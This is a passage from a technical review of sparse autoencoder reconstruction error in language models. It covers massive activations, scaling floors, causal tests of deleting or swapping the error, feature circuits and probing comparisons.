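In the bypass, Delisle and Tan subtract the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back before passing the reconstruction to the model. The model therefore still receives the signal it uses for attention sinks. The error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models, and the added loss fell by up to 43.8%.

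Part of the gain comes from freeing features to encode the rest of the activation. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of a standard SAE's 64 active features in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen pointed partly along PC1. The bypass does use one extra number, the PC1 component. When Delisle and Tan cut the SAE to 63 active features to compensate, Qwen kept 99.4% of the improvement and three other models kept 68–80%.

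PC1 also distorts the common ranking of features by how much the loss rises when each one is ablated. A TopK SAE can rebuild PC1 with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose perpendicular components cancel. For example, two features that each lie 75 degrees from PC1, on opposite sides, can together rebuild a PC1 component of length *a* exactly. Removing both leaves a squared error of *a*², but removing only one leaves 3.7*a*², because nothing cancels the remaining feature's perpendicular component. Each feature therefore looks very important when ablated alone, although the choice of this pair was arbitrary.

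In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Across the affected models, the bypass raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. A large ablation effect can thus come from how an SAE happened to divide up a signal.

How much this matters depends on how researchers prepare the activations. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs rescale every activation to the same length. For these SAEs, FVU outside PC1 was 10.9 times total FVU in the original space and 1.03 times in the rescaled space. For Qwen Scope, a public set of SAEs, the median of this ratio was 98.8, and removing the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths lowered it to about 1.03 in the layers tested. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the ratio was close to 1 without this removal.

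Even with the bypass to correct for PC1, the SAEs for nine models left 11–28% of the remaining variance unexplained.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Researchers sometimes call this unexplained part "dark matter", although Shi and colleagues point out that the name covers several different quantities. Engels and colleagues looked for structure in the unexplained part of activations. They used 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, where massive activations have little effect on FVU. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of them and tested on the rest. They scored the regressions by R², the fraction of a quantity's variance that the regression predicts.

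They first tried to predict how large the error would be, using a single weighted sum of the activation's coordinates:

‖e‖² ≈ a·x + constant

R² was between 0.70 and 0.95, and was lowest in the first and last few layers. Except in the first few layers, the token's identity was a much worse predictor, and so were the length of the activation and the model's loss on the token.

A simple example shows how a linear function can predict a squared length. Suppose the SAE has missed two features with perpendicular directions y₁ and y₂, whose strengths are always 3 and 1 when they are active. Let a = 3y₁ + y₂. If both are active, a·x is 9 + 1 = 10, which is exactly the squared length of the error. If only the first is active, a·x and the squared length are both 9. The prediction gets worse when strengths vary or directions overlap, but one would expect a high R² if much of the error consists of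 features that the SAE has not learned.

Predicting the error itself is harder, because every coordinate has to be right. Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix B so that

e ≈ Bx + constant

R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, and it fell as SAEs gained more features or used more of them per token. If the missing features lie at right angles to the learned ones, B can pick out their part of x. The cosine similarity between Bx and x was about 0.5, which suggests that B did more than correct shrinkage. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% too short, but if B had only corrected for that, Bx would have pointed in the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity near 1.

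The regression divides the error into a linear part, Bx, and a nonlinear part, e − Bx. The nonlinear FVU is the fraction of the activation's variance that remains unexplained after adding Bx to the reconstruction. In the middle layers of both Gemma 2 models, it stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew, provided the number of active features per token stayed the same. In other layers, it fell somewhat.

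Total FVU can fall while its nonlinear part stays constant. If an SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and a linear map predicts 60% of its error, the nonlinear part is 0.12. If a wider SAE has an FVU of 0.20 and a linear map predicts 40% of its error, the nonlinear part is still 0.12, and all the improvement comes from the linear part, which falls from 0.18 to 0.08.

Engels and colleagues explain this by dividing the error into three sources:

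e = absent features + dense signal + introduced error

Absent features are ones the SAE has not learned yet. A dense signal spreads over too many directions for a few features to capture. Introduced error comes from the SAE's mistakes about features it has learned, such as a wrong coefficient or a slightly wrong direction. On this account, the linear part of the error is mostly absent features and dense signal, while the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error. Widening an SAE reduces only the error from absent features.

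To check this account against known answers, they treated an SAE's own reconstructions as activations, hid some of its features to simulate absent ones, and added random noise to the activations (for the dense signal) or to the SAE's output (for introduced error). The regression's estimates correlated with the two kinds of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. However, the method failed on activations built from random directions, where the supposedly constant part changed as they hid more features, even without any noise. The explanation therefore depends on real activations resembling SAE reconstructions, which is uncertain because the question is what those reconstructions leave out.

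More direct evidence comes from training new SAEs on each part of the error. Engels and colleagues did this for a Gemma 2 9B SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the linear part had an FVU of about 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the one trained on the nonlinear part, and its features scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but small. Both SAEs left more than half the variance unexplained, so even the linear part is far from a neat set of sparse features.

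Engels and colleagues separately added the linear and nonlinear parts of the error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the SAE's added loss disappeared. Each part recovered roughly the share that its size predicted, though the linear part may have recovered slightly more. The nonlinear part therefore also affects the model's output, even if most of it comes from the SAE's own mistakes.

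A slower procedure for choosing the active features and their coefficients lowered total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. If most of that part is error that the SAE introduces, then better selection from the same dictionary removes little of it. SAE outputs from earlier parts of the model predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error. The SAE's own output predicted 50%, but this is partly circular because the calculation of the nonlinear error includes that output.

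### The scaling floor

If part of the error stays constant as SAEs grow, then FVU should level off above zero. Gao and colleagues had already seen a sign of this in GPT-4. Their fits improved substantially when they added a term that does not depend on the number of features. With *n* features, of which *k* are active, the fitted law is

FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

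The first term shrinks as *n* grows, leaving the second as a floor on the FVU. With 32 active features, the floor is about 0.20, and an SAE with 16 million features has a predicted FVU of about 0.30. Doubling the number of features lowers the predicted FVU only to 0.29. Halving the first term would take about 70 times as many features. Allowing 128 active features lowers the floor to about 0.18. The law applies only when *k* is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as *k* approaches the number of dimensions.

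Engels and colleagues fitted a similar curve to the Gemma Scope SAEs. The curve leveled off above the nonlinear FVU, so some linear error would remain even in very large SAEs. They attribute this remaining error to the dense signal. They also found that larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly. If these trends continue, adding features will not be enough to remove the error, and researchers will need a different kind of dictionary, such as one that adds a small dense component to the sparse features.

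Still, the floor is an extrapolation from SAEs of limited size. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature per token, by having a separate direction for every possible activation, though its features would be useless. The floor therefore describes only how SAEs improve over the sizes researchers have trained. Its cause is unsettled, but Gao and colleagues suggest unstructured noise or some other kind of structure in the activations.

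Curvature is one possible source of the reconstruction error. Suppose the activations lie on a circle and the SAE can use only one feature per token. With 8 evenly spaced directions, the worst-placed point loses 15% of its squared length. With 16 directions it loses 3.8%, and with 32 about 1%. The error keeps falling toward zero as directions are added, so curvature alone does not prove that there is an error floor, as Shi and colleagues point out.

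The number of dimensions matters much more. Halving the gaps between directions takes twice as many directions on a circle, but about 2^D times as many on a surface with D dimensions, or about a million times as many for D = 20. An error that falls this slowly would be hard to distinguish from one that has stopped falling, over any range of sizes that researchers can train.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for this pattern in 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They estimated the shape of each layer's activations, including how many dimensions they vary in locally and how sharply they curve. These estimates predicted how fast reconstruction improved with SAE size more accurately than layer depth alone. In a separate experiment on 150 artificial surfaces, the number of dimensions governed the rate of improvement, and curvature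 governed the error that remained in the largest SAE.

The evidence for an actual error floor is weaker. For most layers, Gemma Scope has SAEs in only the same two sizes, too few to estimate a floor. At the six layers with a wider range of sizes, the fitted floors followed the predicted order. This order is consistent with the geometric explanation, but six floors, each extrapolated from a few sizes, are not enough to rule out other explanations.

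An SAE could also waste capacity on curved structure. In the circle example, going from 16 to 32 directions lowers the error, but the extra features only divide the same circle more finely. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines whether SAEs could scale badly for this reason, using a model in which an SAE divides its features among several curved structures.

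### SAEs trained on medical text

If much of the linear error consists of features that did not fit in the dictionary, an SAE that covers fewer subjects should leave less of it. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested this in *Resurrecting the Salmon* by training JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 195,000 medical questions and answers (about 50 million tokens). They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope SAEs of similar size, which were trained on broad text.

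The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more variance and scored higher on loss recovered. They also learned more specific features. One responded to infectious mononucleosis and another to the role of hair cells in hearing, while the Gemma Scope features that the paper lists for comparison included ones for the words "often" and "get". O'Neill and colleagues repeated the regressions of Engels and colleagues on the 9B model. Linear maps predicted the medical SAEs' error, and the size of that error, less well than they did for Gemma Scope.

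This is good evidence that some of the linear error in a general SAE comes from limited capacity, but it does not show that narrow training removes the remaining error. O'Neill and colleagues report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs, which means that their nonlinear error is a larger fraction of the activations' variance, even though their total error is smaller. They conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature needed for its domain, but the remaining nonlinear error could still contain information that the model uses.

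The comparison also favors the medical SAEs because their training questions and answers share a uniform format. An SAE trained on medical questions and answers may miss what the model represents in text on other subjects.

### Features that can remain in the error

An SAE with a limited number of features has to leave some out, and the training loss partly determines which. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, worked out conditions for this in an idealized SAE with nonnegative coefficients, feature directions of length one and an L1 penalty weighted by 2λ. Dorrell asked when a missing feature can remain in the error without creating a way to improve the features already in the dictionary. Let the missing feature have direction u, and let s be its strength minus its average strength, with variance σ². For a learned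 feature with direction w, the condition is

λ · s_min / σ² ≤ −w·u ≤ λ · s_max / σ²

where s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest values of s on tokens where the learned feature is inactive.

The condition compares the possible reduction in error with the increase in the L1 penalty needed to achieve it. If w and u overlap, the SAE can reduce the error by making the learned feature's coefficient rise and fall with the missing feature. But the coefficient cannot go below zero, so the SAE first has to raise it on all tokens, including those where it was inactive, which increases the L1 penalty. The missing feature stays in the error if the penalty would increase by more than the error would fall.

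Suppose the missing feature is active on 10% of tokens, always with strength 1, and λ is 0.1. Then s is −0.1 or 0.9, and σ² is 0.09. If both values occur while the learned feature is inactive, the condition allows an overlap w·u of up to about 0.11. For a feature three times as strong, the limit falls to about 0.04, so a strong feature can stay in the error only if it is nearly perpendicular to each learned feature or points away from it. A larger penalty raises the limit.

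Features that vary independently of the learned ones can easily meet the condition, but features in a hierarchy usually cannot. If the dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador", the missing feature is always absent when "dog" is inactive, so s_min and s_max are equal and only one exact overlap satisfies the condition. The loss therefore almost always falls if the "dog" feature absorbs some of the "labrador" direction, even when the model represents the two at right angles. Part of a learned feature may then belong to a concept that the SAE did not separate out.

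In the idealized problem, adding another feature can no longer lower the loss once the length of the error is at most λ on every token. A wide enough dictionary would reach this point, and the penalty would cause any error that remained. The larger error floor in the fitted scaling laws must then come from something the idealized problem leaves out, such as limited dictionary size, imperfect training or the encoder.

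Dorrell tested the theory on GPT-2 SAEs trained on general web text. When he applied them to code, the clearest violations of the condition on missing features involved whitespace. Features that responded to formatting in ordinary text responded to indentation in code, and the error contained structure that an SAE trained on code could have captured. The contents of the error therefore depend on the text as well as the model. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they apply to the idealized L1 problem, not to JumpReLU or TopK encoders.

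## Whether the reconstruction error changes the model's output

The model may not depend on the reconstruction error, even when the error is large and much of it is predictable. Researchers test this by changing the error and running the model. The simplest test deletes the error by replacing the activation x with its reconstruction x̂. Other tests delete the errors at many layers at once, or combine the features of one prompt with the error of another. Researchers also train probes, which are small classifiers that predict some fact from an activation. A probe can show that the features or the error contain information, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it.

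### Gurnee's comparison with random points

Deleting the error moves the activation from x to x̂, and any move of that length might change the output. Wes Gurnee's 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small therefore included a control. For each activation, Gurnee picked a random point at the same distance from x as the reconstruction:

x_rand = x + ‖e‖·u

where u is a vector of length one in a random direction. Gurnee ran the model with x̂ in place of x, ran it again with x_rand, and measured how far each run's predictions diverged from the original ones. If SAE errors behaved like random noise, the two KL divergences would be about equal.

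In the residual stream, the reconstruction's KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times the random point's, depending on the layer. Gurnee tested 16,000 passages of 128 tokens, replacing every token's activation at one layer at a time. The increase in loss was similarly two to four times as large. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. This makes sense because those SAEs replace only one term added to the residual stream, whereas a residual-stream SAE replaces the sum of everything that earlier layers added.

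Gurnee checked several simple explanations for the gap. It remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token, so it did not depend on SAE errors at neighboring tokens reinforcing one another while random errors cancel. It also did not come from reconstructions being too short, or from a few extreme tokens, since the whole distribution of divergences had shifted. The size of the gap varied a lot from token to token. When each reconstruction was compared with 500 random points, many changed the output about as much as the average random point, and many others changed it far more. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reports that the result puzzled interpretability researchers and came to be known as the pathological behavior of SAE errors.

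### A more realistic control

The trouble lay in the control. For a small change δ to an activation, the KL divergence is approximately

½ δᵀFδ

where F is a matrix that records how sensitive the output is in each direction. A random δ spreads its squared length evenly over all dimensions, including those in which activations hardly vary and to which the model may hardly respond.

Suppose activations have 100 dimensions but vary in only 20, and the output depends equally on those 20 and not at all on the other 80. A random vector has on average 20% of its squared length in those 20 dimensions. An SAE trained on these activations learns features in the same 20 dimensions, so its error lies there too. The error then causes five times the KL divergence that a random vector of the same length does, even if the error's direction within the 20 dimensions is arbitrary.

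In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) gradually moved the activation of the last token in a ten-token passage and measured how the predictions changed. The output barely changed until they had rotated a real activation by about 40 degrees, but it began to change at once when they started from an artificial activation with realistic mean and covariance. They tentatively attribute the plateau around real activations to the network filtering out small amounts of interference. They also found that directions chosen uniformly at random had much less effect than directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations, which makes uniformly random noise a poor baseline. They did not test SAE errors.

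Lee and Heimersheim did, after correcting a flaw in that earlier work. Heimersheim and Mendel had moved each activation x toward another activation x′, in the direction x′ − x. This direction includes −x, so part of its effect comes from removing what was already there. The improved control uses two unrelated activations:

δ = ‖e‖ · (x₁ − x₂)/‖x₁ − x₂‖

If activations are sums of features, the constant offset cancels in x₁ − x₂, leaving a mixture of feature directions. The control therefore perturbs the model with the kind of content its activations normally carry. Replacing the real activations x₁ and x₂ with random vectors of matching covariance made little difference.

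Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's gap with evenly random noise, but the gap mostly closed with the new control. At layer 6, SAEs with different numbers of active features had almost the same average KL divergence as the control. The match was looser at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain the variation. Engels and colleagues summarize the reply as making the effect disappear, which is fair for layer 6 but somewhat too strong for the model as a whole. The pattern was also less clear in the individual curves that Lee and Heimersheim inspected than in the averages. The match also seems to conflict with *Variance Is Not Importance*, which found that GPT-2's average sensitivity was about equal in all directions.

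In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 responded almost identically when they moved an activation toward another real activation and when they moved it toward the SAE reconstruction of that second activation. Activations they assembled from SAE features were less realistic. Even when the features had realistic statistics, these activations lacked the plateaus that surround real ones.

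Gurnee's claim is partly right. Deleting the error does change the output, and by more than adding noise of the same length in a uniformly random direction. But SAE errors are not unusually harmful, because they do roughly as much damage as an equal amount of arbitrary but realistic content. This is still evidence against treating the whole error as interference, since a network that filtered the error out should have responded less to losing it than to the realistic content.

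Training can push the error into directions that affect the model's output less. End-to-end SAEs are trained to minimize the change in the model's predictions rather than the squared error. Lee and Heimersheim scaled these SAEs' error vectors to various lengths and found that the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose steeply. Two typical activations at that layer are about 82 apart. An end-to-end SAE can therefore have a large reconstruction error with little effect on the output. However, its individual features did not affect the output more strongly than those of ordinary SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that its feature directions are more evenly spread over the space.

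### Task scores with one layer replaced

A rise in average loss does not show which abilities suffer. Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted reconstructions into GPT-2 small and tested it on 1,000 questions from LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model has to predict a particular word from the passage before it. The unmodified model got 26.6% right. Replacing a late layer's activations lowered accuracy much more than replacing an early layer's, which had little effect. Loss did not fully predict accuracy even on the same questions, since replacing the final layer led to lower accuracy than replacing the one before it, at about the same loss.

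The error also depends on the length of the text. Anders and Bloom's SAEs were trained on 128-token passages. On longer passages, their reconstructions deteriorated sharply, especially in the early layers, and so did the model's predictions. An SAE's error on short passages may therefore understate its error on long documents.

Replacing one activation with its reconstruction sometimes barely affects task performance. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a study of how prompts adapt a language model to a task, replacing one selected activation this way changed the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by at most 0.014 on 500 test examples. But an SAE can preserve a task score and still miss a small difference between two versions of a model. In the early layers, the reconstruction error was larger than the difference under study, so the paper analyzed SAE features only in late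 layers.

In one recent case, deleting the error improves the predictions. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, trained a TopK SAE on several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, they picked the layer whose activation h scored highest on

s = ∇J · h

Here J is the log-probability of the next token, and ∇J is its gradient with respect to h. Zeng and colleagues then replaced only that layer's activation with its sparse reconstruction. With 64 active features, the loss fell by 0.20 nats, while an ordinary TopK SAE at a fixed layer raised it by 0.10. They conclude that the sparse reconstruction removes parts of the activation that do not help the prediction. Adding some of the error back raised the loss, as expected under this explanation.

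However, in the main experiments J uses the actual next token, which a model does not know when it makes a prediction. The activation contains no information about that token beyond what the earlier text provides, but the choice of layer does. Suppose a replacement at one layer always favors "cat" over "dog", and a replacement at another layer always favors "dog" over "cat". Choosing the layer with knowledge of the right word would lower the loss every time, even if neither replacement removed any noise. This kind of effect could account for some of the gain. A lower loss also does not show that a reconstruction is faithful, since a faithful one would leave the model's predictions unchanged, including the bad ones.

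### Errors that accumulate across layers

Explaining a whole model requires SAEs at many layers. According to *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, each SAE introduces only a little noise, but the combined errors of many SAEs nearly destroy the model's performance.

The errors add up, but replacing an earlier layer also gives later SAEs activations unlike those they were trained on, which came from the unmodified model. In GPT-2, Anders and Bloom found that replacing an early layer usually made later SAEs less accurate and less sparse. The layer 9 SAE got worse whichever earlier layer they replaced.

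*ReSAE* (2026) tries to limit this drift. It uses a linear map to predict each selected layer's activation from the reconstruction at the previous selected layer, then subtracts the prediction before applying the SAE. If an earlier replacement shifts the later activation as the map predicts, the subtraction removes the shift, and the SAE receives an input closer to its training data. When several layers were replaced, SAEs that explained less variance preserved the loss better, so explained variance at single layers does not reliably predict how well a set of SAEs will work together.

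### Feature circuits without their error terms

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) avoided the accumulation by keeping the errors. They treated each SAE's features and its error as separate nodes in the model's computation, so the model behaved as before. They could then delete the error nodes to see what the features could do without them.

They worked with Pythia-70M, using SAEs for the residual stream and for the outputs of each attention layer and MLP (the block of neurons in each transformer layer). The errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance. The task was to choose the right verb form after prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". For a circuit C, they kept the selected nodes as they were, replaced every other node with its average, and computed

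faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the model's preference between the two verb forms, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node averaged. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model on average, and 0 means that it does no better than the averages.

With error nodes allowed, circuits of fewer than 100 nodes reached most of the full model's performance. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely reduced performance, and adding more features could not fully restore it. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes reduced performance less. As in Gurnee's experiment, errors in the residual stream mattered more than errors in what a single component adds to it.

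Marks and colleagues also ran the reverse test, leaving every error node in place and replacing a few of the circuit's most important nodes with their average values. The model could no longer choose the right verb form, so the errors alone were not enough to do the task, and the model needed the features as well.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes an incentive problem with keeping error nodes. Without them, a better SAE gives a more faithful circuit of the same size, but error nodes let information bypass the features. In the extreme case, an SAE that reconstructs nothing leaves the whole activation in its error, so a circuit made only of error nodes would have a perfect faithfulness score of 1 while explaining nothing. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless researchers also report how much of it depends on the error nodes.

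### Restoring later features after deleting the errors

*What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a post by a team from the AI Safety Camp research program, repeats the test on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, and looks at where the damage occurs. The team first found a flaw in the faithfulness score. When the full model barely prefers the correct verb, m(M) is close to m(∅), and dividing by their difference gives extreme values. Suppose m(∅) is 0 and the circuit's preference is 1. If the full model's preference is 5, the score is 0.2, but if the full model's preference is 0.1, the score is 10.

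The team therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the full model strongly preferred the correct verb. The average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest, a split that the original average had hidden.

On these prompts, the team replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages in every layer except the final two, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. With the errors still averaged, restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values brought faithfulness back to around 0.8. Much of the damage thus came from the model's failure to compute those features. The errors of earlier SAEs contained information that the model normally turns into features that later SAEs can represent.

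It is less clear what the errors contain. The team favors the hypothesis that the model builds some features in steps over several layers, and that the early steps match no feature in the SAEs for those layers. The errors might instead contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn, or deleting the errors might push the activation so far from its usual range that later layers stop working normally. Restoring the errors would repair the output in all three cases, so the repair doesn't show which explanation is correct.

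The damage was also spread across layers. Replacing the errors with their average in a few neighboring early layers left most of the performance intact, while doing so from layer 11 to layer 18 reduced faithfulness to about 0.3. Other parts of the model may have compensated when only a few layers were changed. In a short run of layers, replacing the errors with zeros did more damage than replacing them with their average, which suggests that part of the error is common to all prompts in the task. Yet when the team restored features afterward, recovery was better with zeros than with averages, reaching 1.0 with 100 features in layers 16 to 19. The team found this surprising because zeros should be the more unnatural replacement. These two results make it hard to say how much of the damage reflects lost information.

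### Swapping errors between prompts

Replacing one prompt's reconstruction error with another's is a better way to distinguish lost information from general disruption. If the error only keeps the activation realistic, another prompt's error might work nearly as well. If it contains information specific to the prompt, the swap should push the output toward the other prompt's answer.

A complete version of the test has four runs. Take prompt A, with a singular subject, and prompt B, with a plural one, and let the output be the logit of the plural verb minus the logit of the singular verb. The activation in each run is

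x = D·z(features' prompt) + b + e(error's prompt)

Suppose that the four outputs are as follows.

| | Error from A | Error from B |
|---|---|---|
| Features from A | −4 | −3 |
| Features from B | +2 | +5 |

Going from prompt A to prompt B raises the output by 9. Swapping in only B's features raises it by 6, and swapping in only B's error raises it by 1. The remaining 2 is an interaction, which appears only when both change. The measured effect of the error therefore depends on which features are in place, since B's error adds 1 with A's features but 3 with B's. Reporting only one of these figures could mislead readers about how much the error matters.

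*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) works out the same three-part split for activation patching in general. It divides the total effect into the effect of the patched component alone, the effect of everything that bypasses it, and an interaction between the two. The paper does not study SAEs, but the split also applies to them because later layers combine the features and the error nonlinearly.

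There is a version of this test in the literature, but it uses only one of the two mixed runs. Marks and colleagues define the effect of any node, including an error node, as

m(prompt A, with the node's value from prompt B) − m(prompt A)

For an error node, this is the upper-right cell of the table minus the upper-left one. Researchers usually estimate this difference from gradients instead of running every swap. The AI Safety Camp team compared the gradient estimates with actual swaps of the residual-stream errors at two token positions and found them almost perfectly correlated. In most layers, the other prompt's error pushed the output toward that prompt's verb form, but an error at layer 24 pushed the output away from it.

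This is the best evidence so far that the errors carry prompt-specific information that the model uses. A reader of the post had suggested that the errors might matter only because the reconstruction alone is an unnatural input. The team replied that this would not explain why a swapped error favors the alternative verb, and the reader agreed that the result weakened the objection, though both effects could be present. Engels and colleagues found that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error both add to the loss, but nobody in the exchange had tested them separately in a swap, so it was unclear which part was responsible for the swap's effect.

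No published experiment appears to report all four runs for a set of SAEs. One would also need a control, because combining A's features with B's error makes an activation that the model never produces itself. A natural control is to use the error from another singular prompt. If that swap lowered the model's preference for the correct verb as much as a plural prompt's error did, the cause would be the mismatch between features and error, not the information about number. It would also help to encode the mixed activation again, because the SAE may assign it different features from the ones the experimenter put in.

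A related experiment in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* suggests that the reconstruction error can have a small effect on the output. It compared models adapted to a task by optimized text prompts with models adapted by trained prompt vectors, transferring selected activations between the two and measuring how much of the gap in their output probabilities this closed. Exact activations closed 0.917 of the gap, with an uncertainty of 0.049, and activations passed through the SAE closed 0.868. Dropping the error therefore reduced the fraction closed by about 0.05, no more than the uncertainty. Keeping only the 128 features that changed most closed 0.688 of the gap, so most of the loss in this setting came from leaving out the other features.

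### Probes on features and raw activations

Deleting or swapping the error shows its effect on one behavior at a time. A probe shows what else an activation contains. The usual choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a label as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + c)))

where the weights w and the constant c come from labeled examples, and the e in this formula is the base of natural logarithms. Training one probe on raw activations and another on SAE features shows whether the SAE preserved the information in a form that a simple classifier can use.

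Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, made this comparison in GPT-2 small. They gave the model 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct continuation is "Mary". The model succeeded on 239 and failed on 61. They then used probes to predict the failures from activations at layer 8. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, which is 0.5 for guessing.

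| Input to the probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best single SAE feature | 0.839 |
| Best 10 features | 0.837 |
| Best 20 features | 0.872 |
| Best 50 features | 0.920 |
| Best 100 features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Raw activation (768 numbers) | 0.929 |

The last three scores differ by less than their variation between test folds. So on this task, a probe that uses the SAE's features without the error does not perform measurably worse. The scores for the small feature sets may be slightly too high, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the features on all the prompts, including those they later held out for testing.

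The best single feature is active almost only when the object in the sentence is "the keys", and its automatic label is about encryption keys. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object, and on 19 of the other 255. A yes-or-no check for the word "keys" would catch 42 of the 61 failures and wrongly flag 3 of the 239 successes, for an AUC of 0.838, almost exactly the feature's score. The other features and the raw activation must therefore contain some further information about failure, spread over dozens of features.

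In other tests, run over many datasets in 2025, probes on SAE features did worse on average than logistic regression on raw activations when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly reported that year that SAE probes for detecting harmful intent in users' requests generalized less well to new kinds of request.

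Lost information is one possible reason. If the encoder's matrix of reading directions has full rank, as one would expect with many more features than dimensions, the scores before selection determine x exactly. Any linear probe on x then has an equivalent on the scores, and information is lost only at selection. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) makes the same point about a TopK SAE with 64 active features, and tests probes on the scores before selection. These probes worked no better than probes on the coefficients after selection when each probe received the highest value of every feature over a whole passage. A feature that just misses selection on one token may well be selected on another, so the coefficients for the whole passage can still contain some of what the SAE drops from each token.

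SAE features can also make a better detector. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) uses them to detect answers that contradict or go beyond the documents a model was given. On one benchmark with Llama2-7B, its detector reached an AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.671 to 0.746 for several detectors that use the model's hidden states or other internal signals. SAE features are computed from the hidden states, so they can make information easier to use but cannot add any. The comparison does not isolate the SAE's effect, because the detector also used each feature's maximum over the answer, a selection of the most informative features, and a more flexible classifier than logistic regression.

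A good probe score is also weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs with randomly fixed feature directions or activation patterns scored 0.69 on probing with a few features, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. Almost any reasonable way of dividing up the activation preserves much of what these probes measure.

### Probing the error alone

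Researchers can train a probe on e alone to test whether the SAE discarded information, but a high score would not be enough to show that it did, because a reconstruction that is too short leaves a scaled-down copy of the features in the error. If an SAE shrank every coefficient by a tenth and made no other mistake, the error would be e = 0.1x (ignoring the offset), and a probe could recover as much from e as from x. Yet the SAE would have lost no information, because the reconstruction would contain the same signal at nine times the size.

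A fairer comparison is between a probe on the features and a probe on the features plus the error. If the second probe does better on new data, the error contains usable information that the features lack. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scores suggest no such gain on their task, since a probe on the raw activation, which includes both parts, did no better than a probe on all the features. They did not probe the error separately. Where SAE probes do worse than probes on raw activations, the missing information may be in the error, but the SAE probes could also do worse because they have thousands more inputs to fit from the same number of examples.

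### Information that the model does not use

Even a perfect probe on the error would leave open whether the model uses what the probe found. Let w be the probe's direction, with length one, and let g be the gradient of the model's output with respect to the activation. Removing the activation's component along w changes the output by about

−(w·x)(w·g)

The probe's accuracy depends on how w·x differs between labels. The change in output from removing the component along w also depends on w·g, which the probe doesn't measure. If w and g are perpendicular, removing the component has no first-order effect on the output, however accurate the probe is.

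A network can easily contain directions that a probe can decode but later layers don't use. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both record whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and later layers read only x₁. A probe on x₂ is perfectly accurate, but ablating x₂ doesn't change the output. An SAE that kept x₁ and left x₂ in its error would lose decodable information but no part of the mechanism. The model may also use a component that no probe finds, because nobody trained a probe for the right label or because a linear classifier cannot decode it.

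Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argues more broadly in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that methods that study activations in isolation tend to find features that describe the activations' statistics, which need not be the features the model uses in its computation. This applies to the error as well as to the reconstruction. Structure in the error, such as the linear predictability that Engels and colleagues found, might reflect the data that passed through the model and play no role in later layers. In the discussion under the piece, one of its writers agrees that the argument does not rule out studying activations in isolation.

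Moghadasi and Ghaderi's best feature, the "keys" feature, predicted the model's failures very well. To test whether it also caused them, they subtracted its contribution at every token of the 45 prompts with "the keys". If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two.

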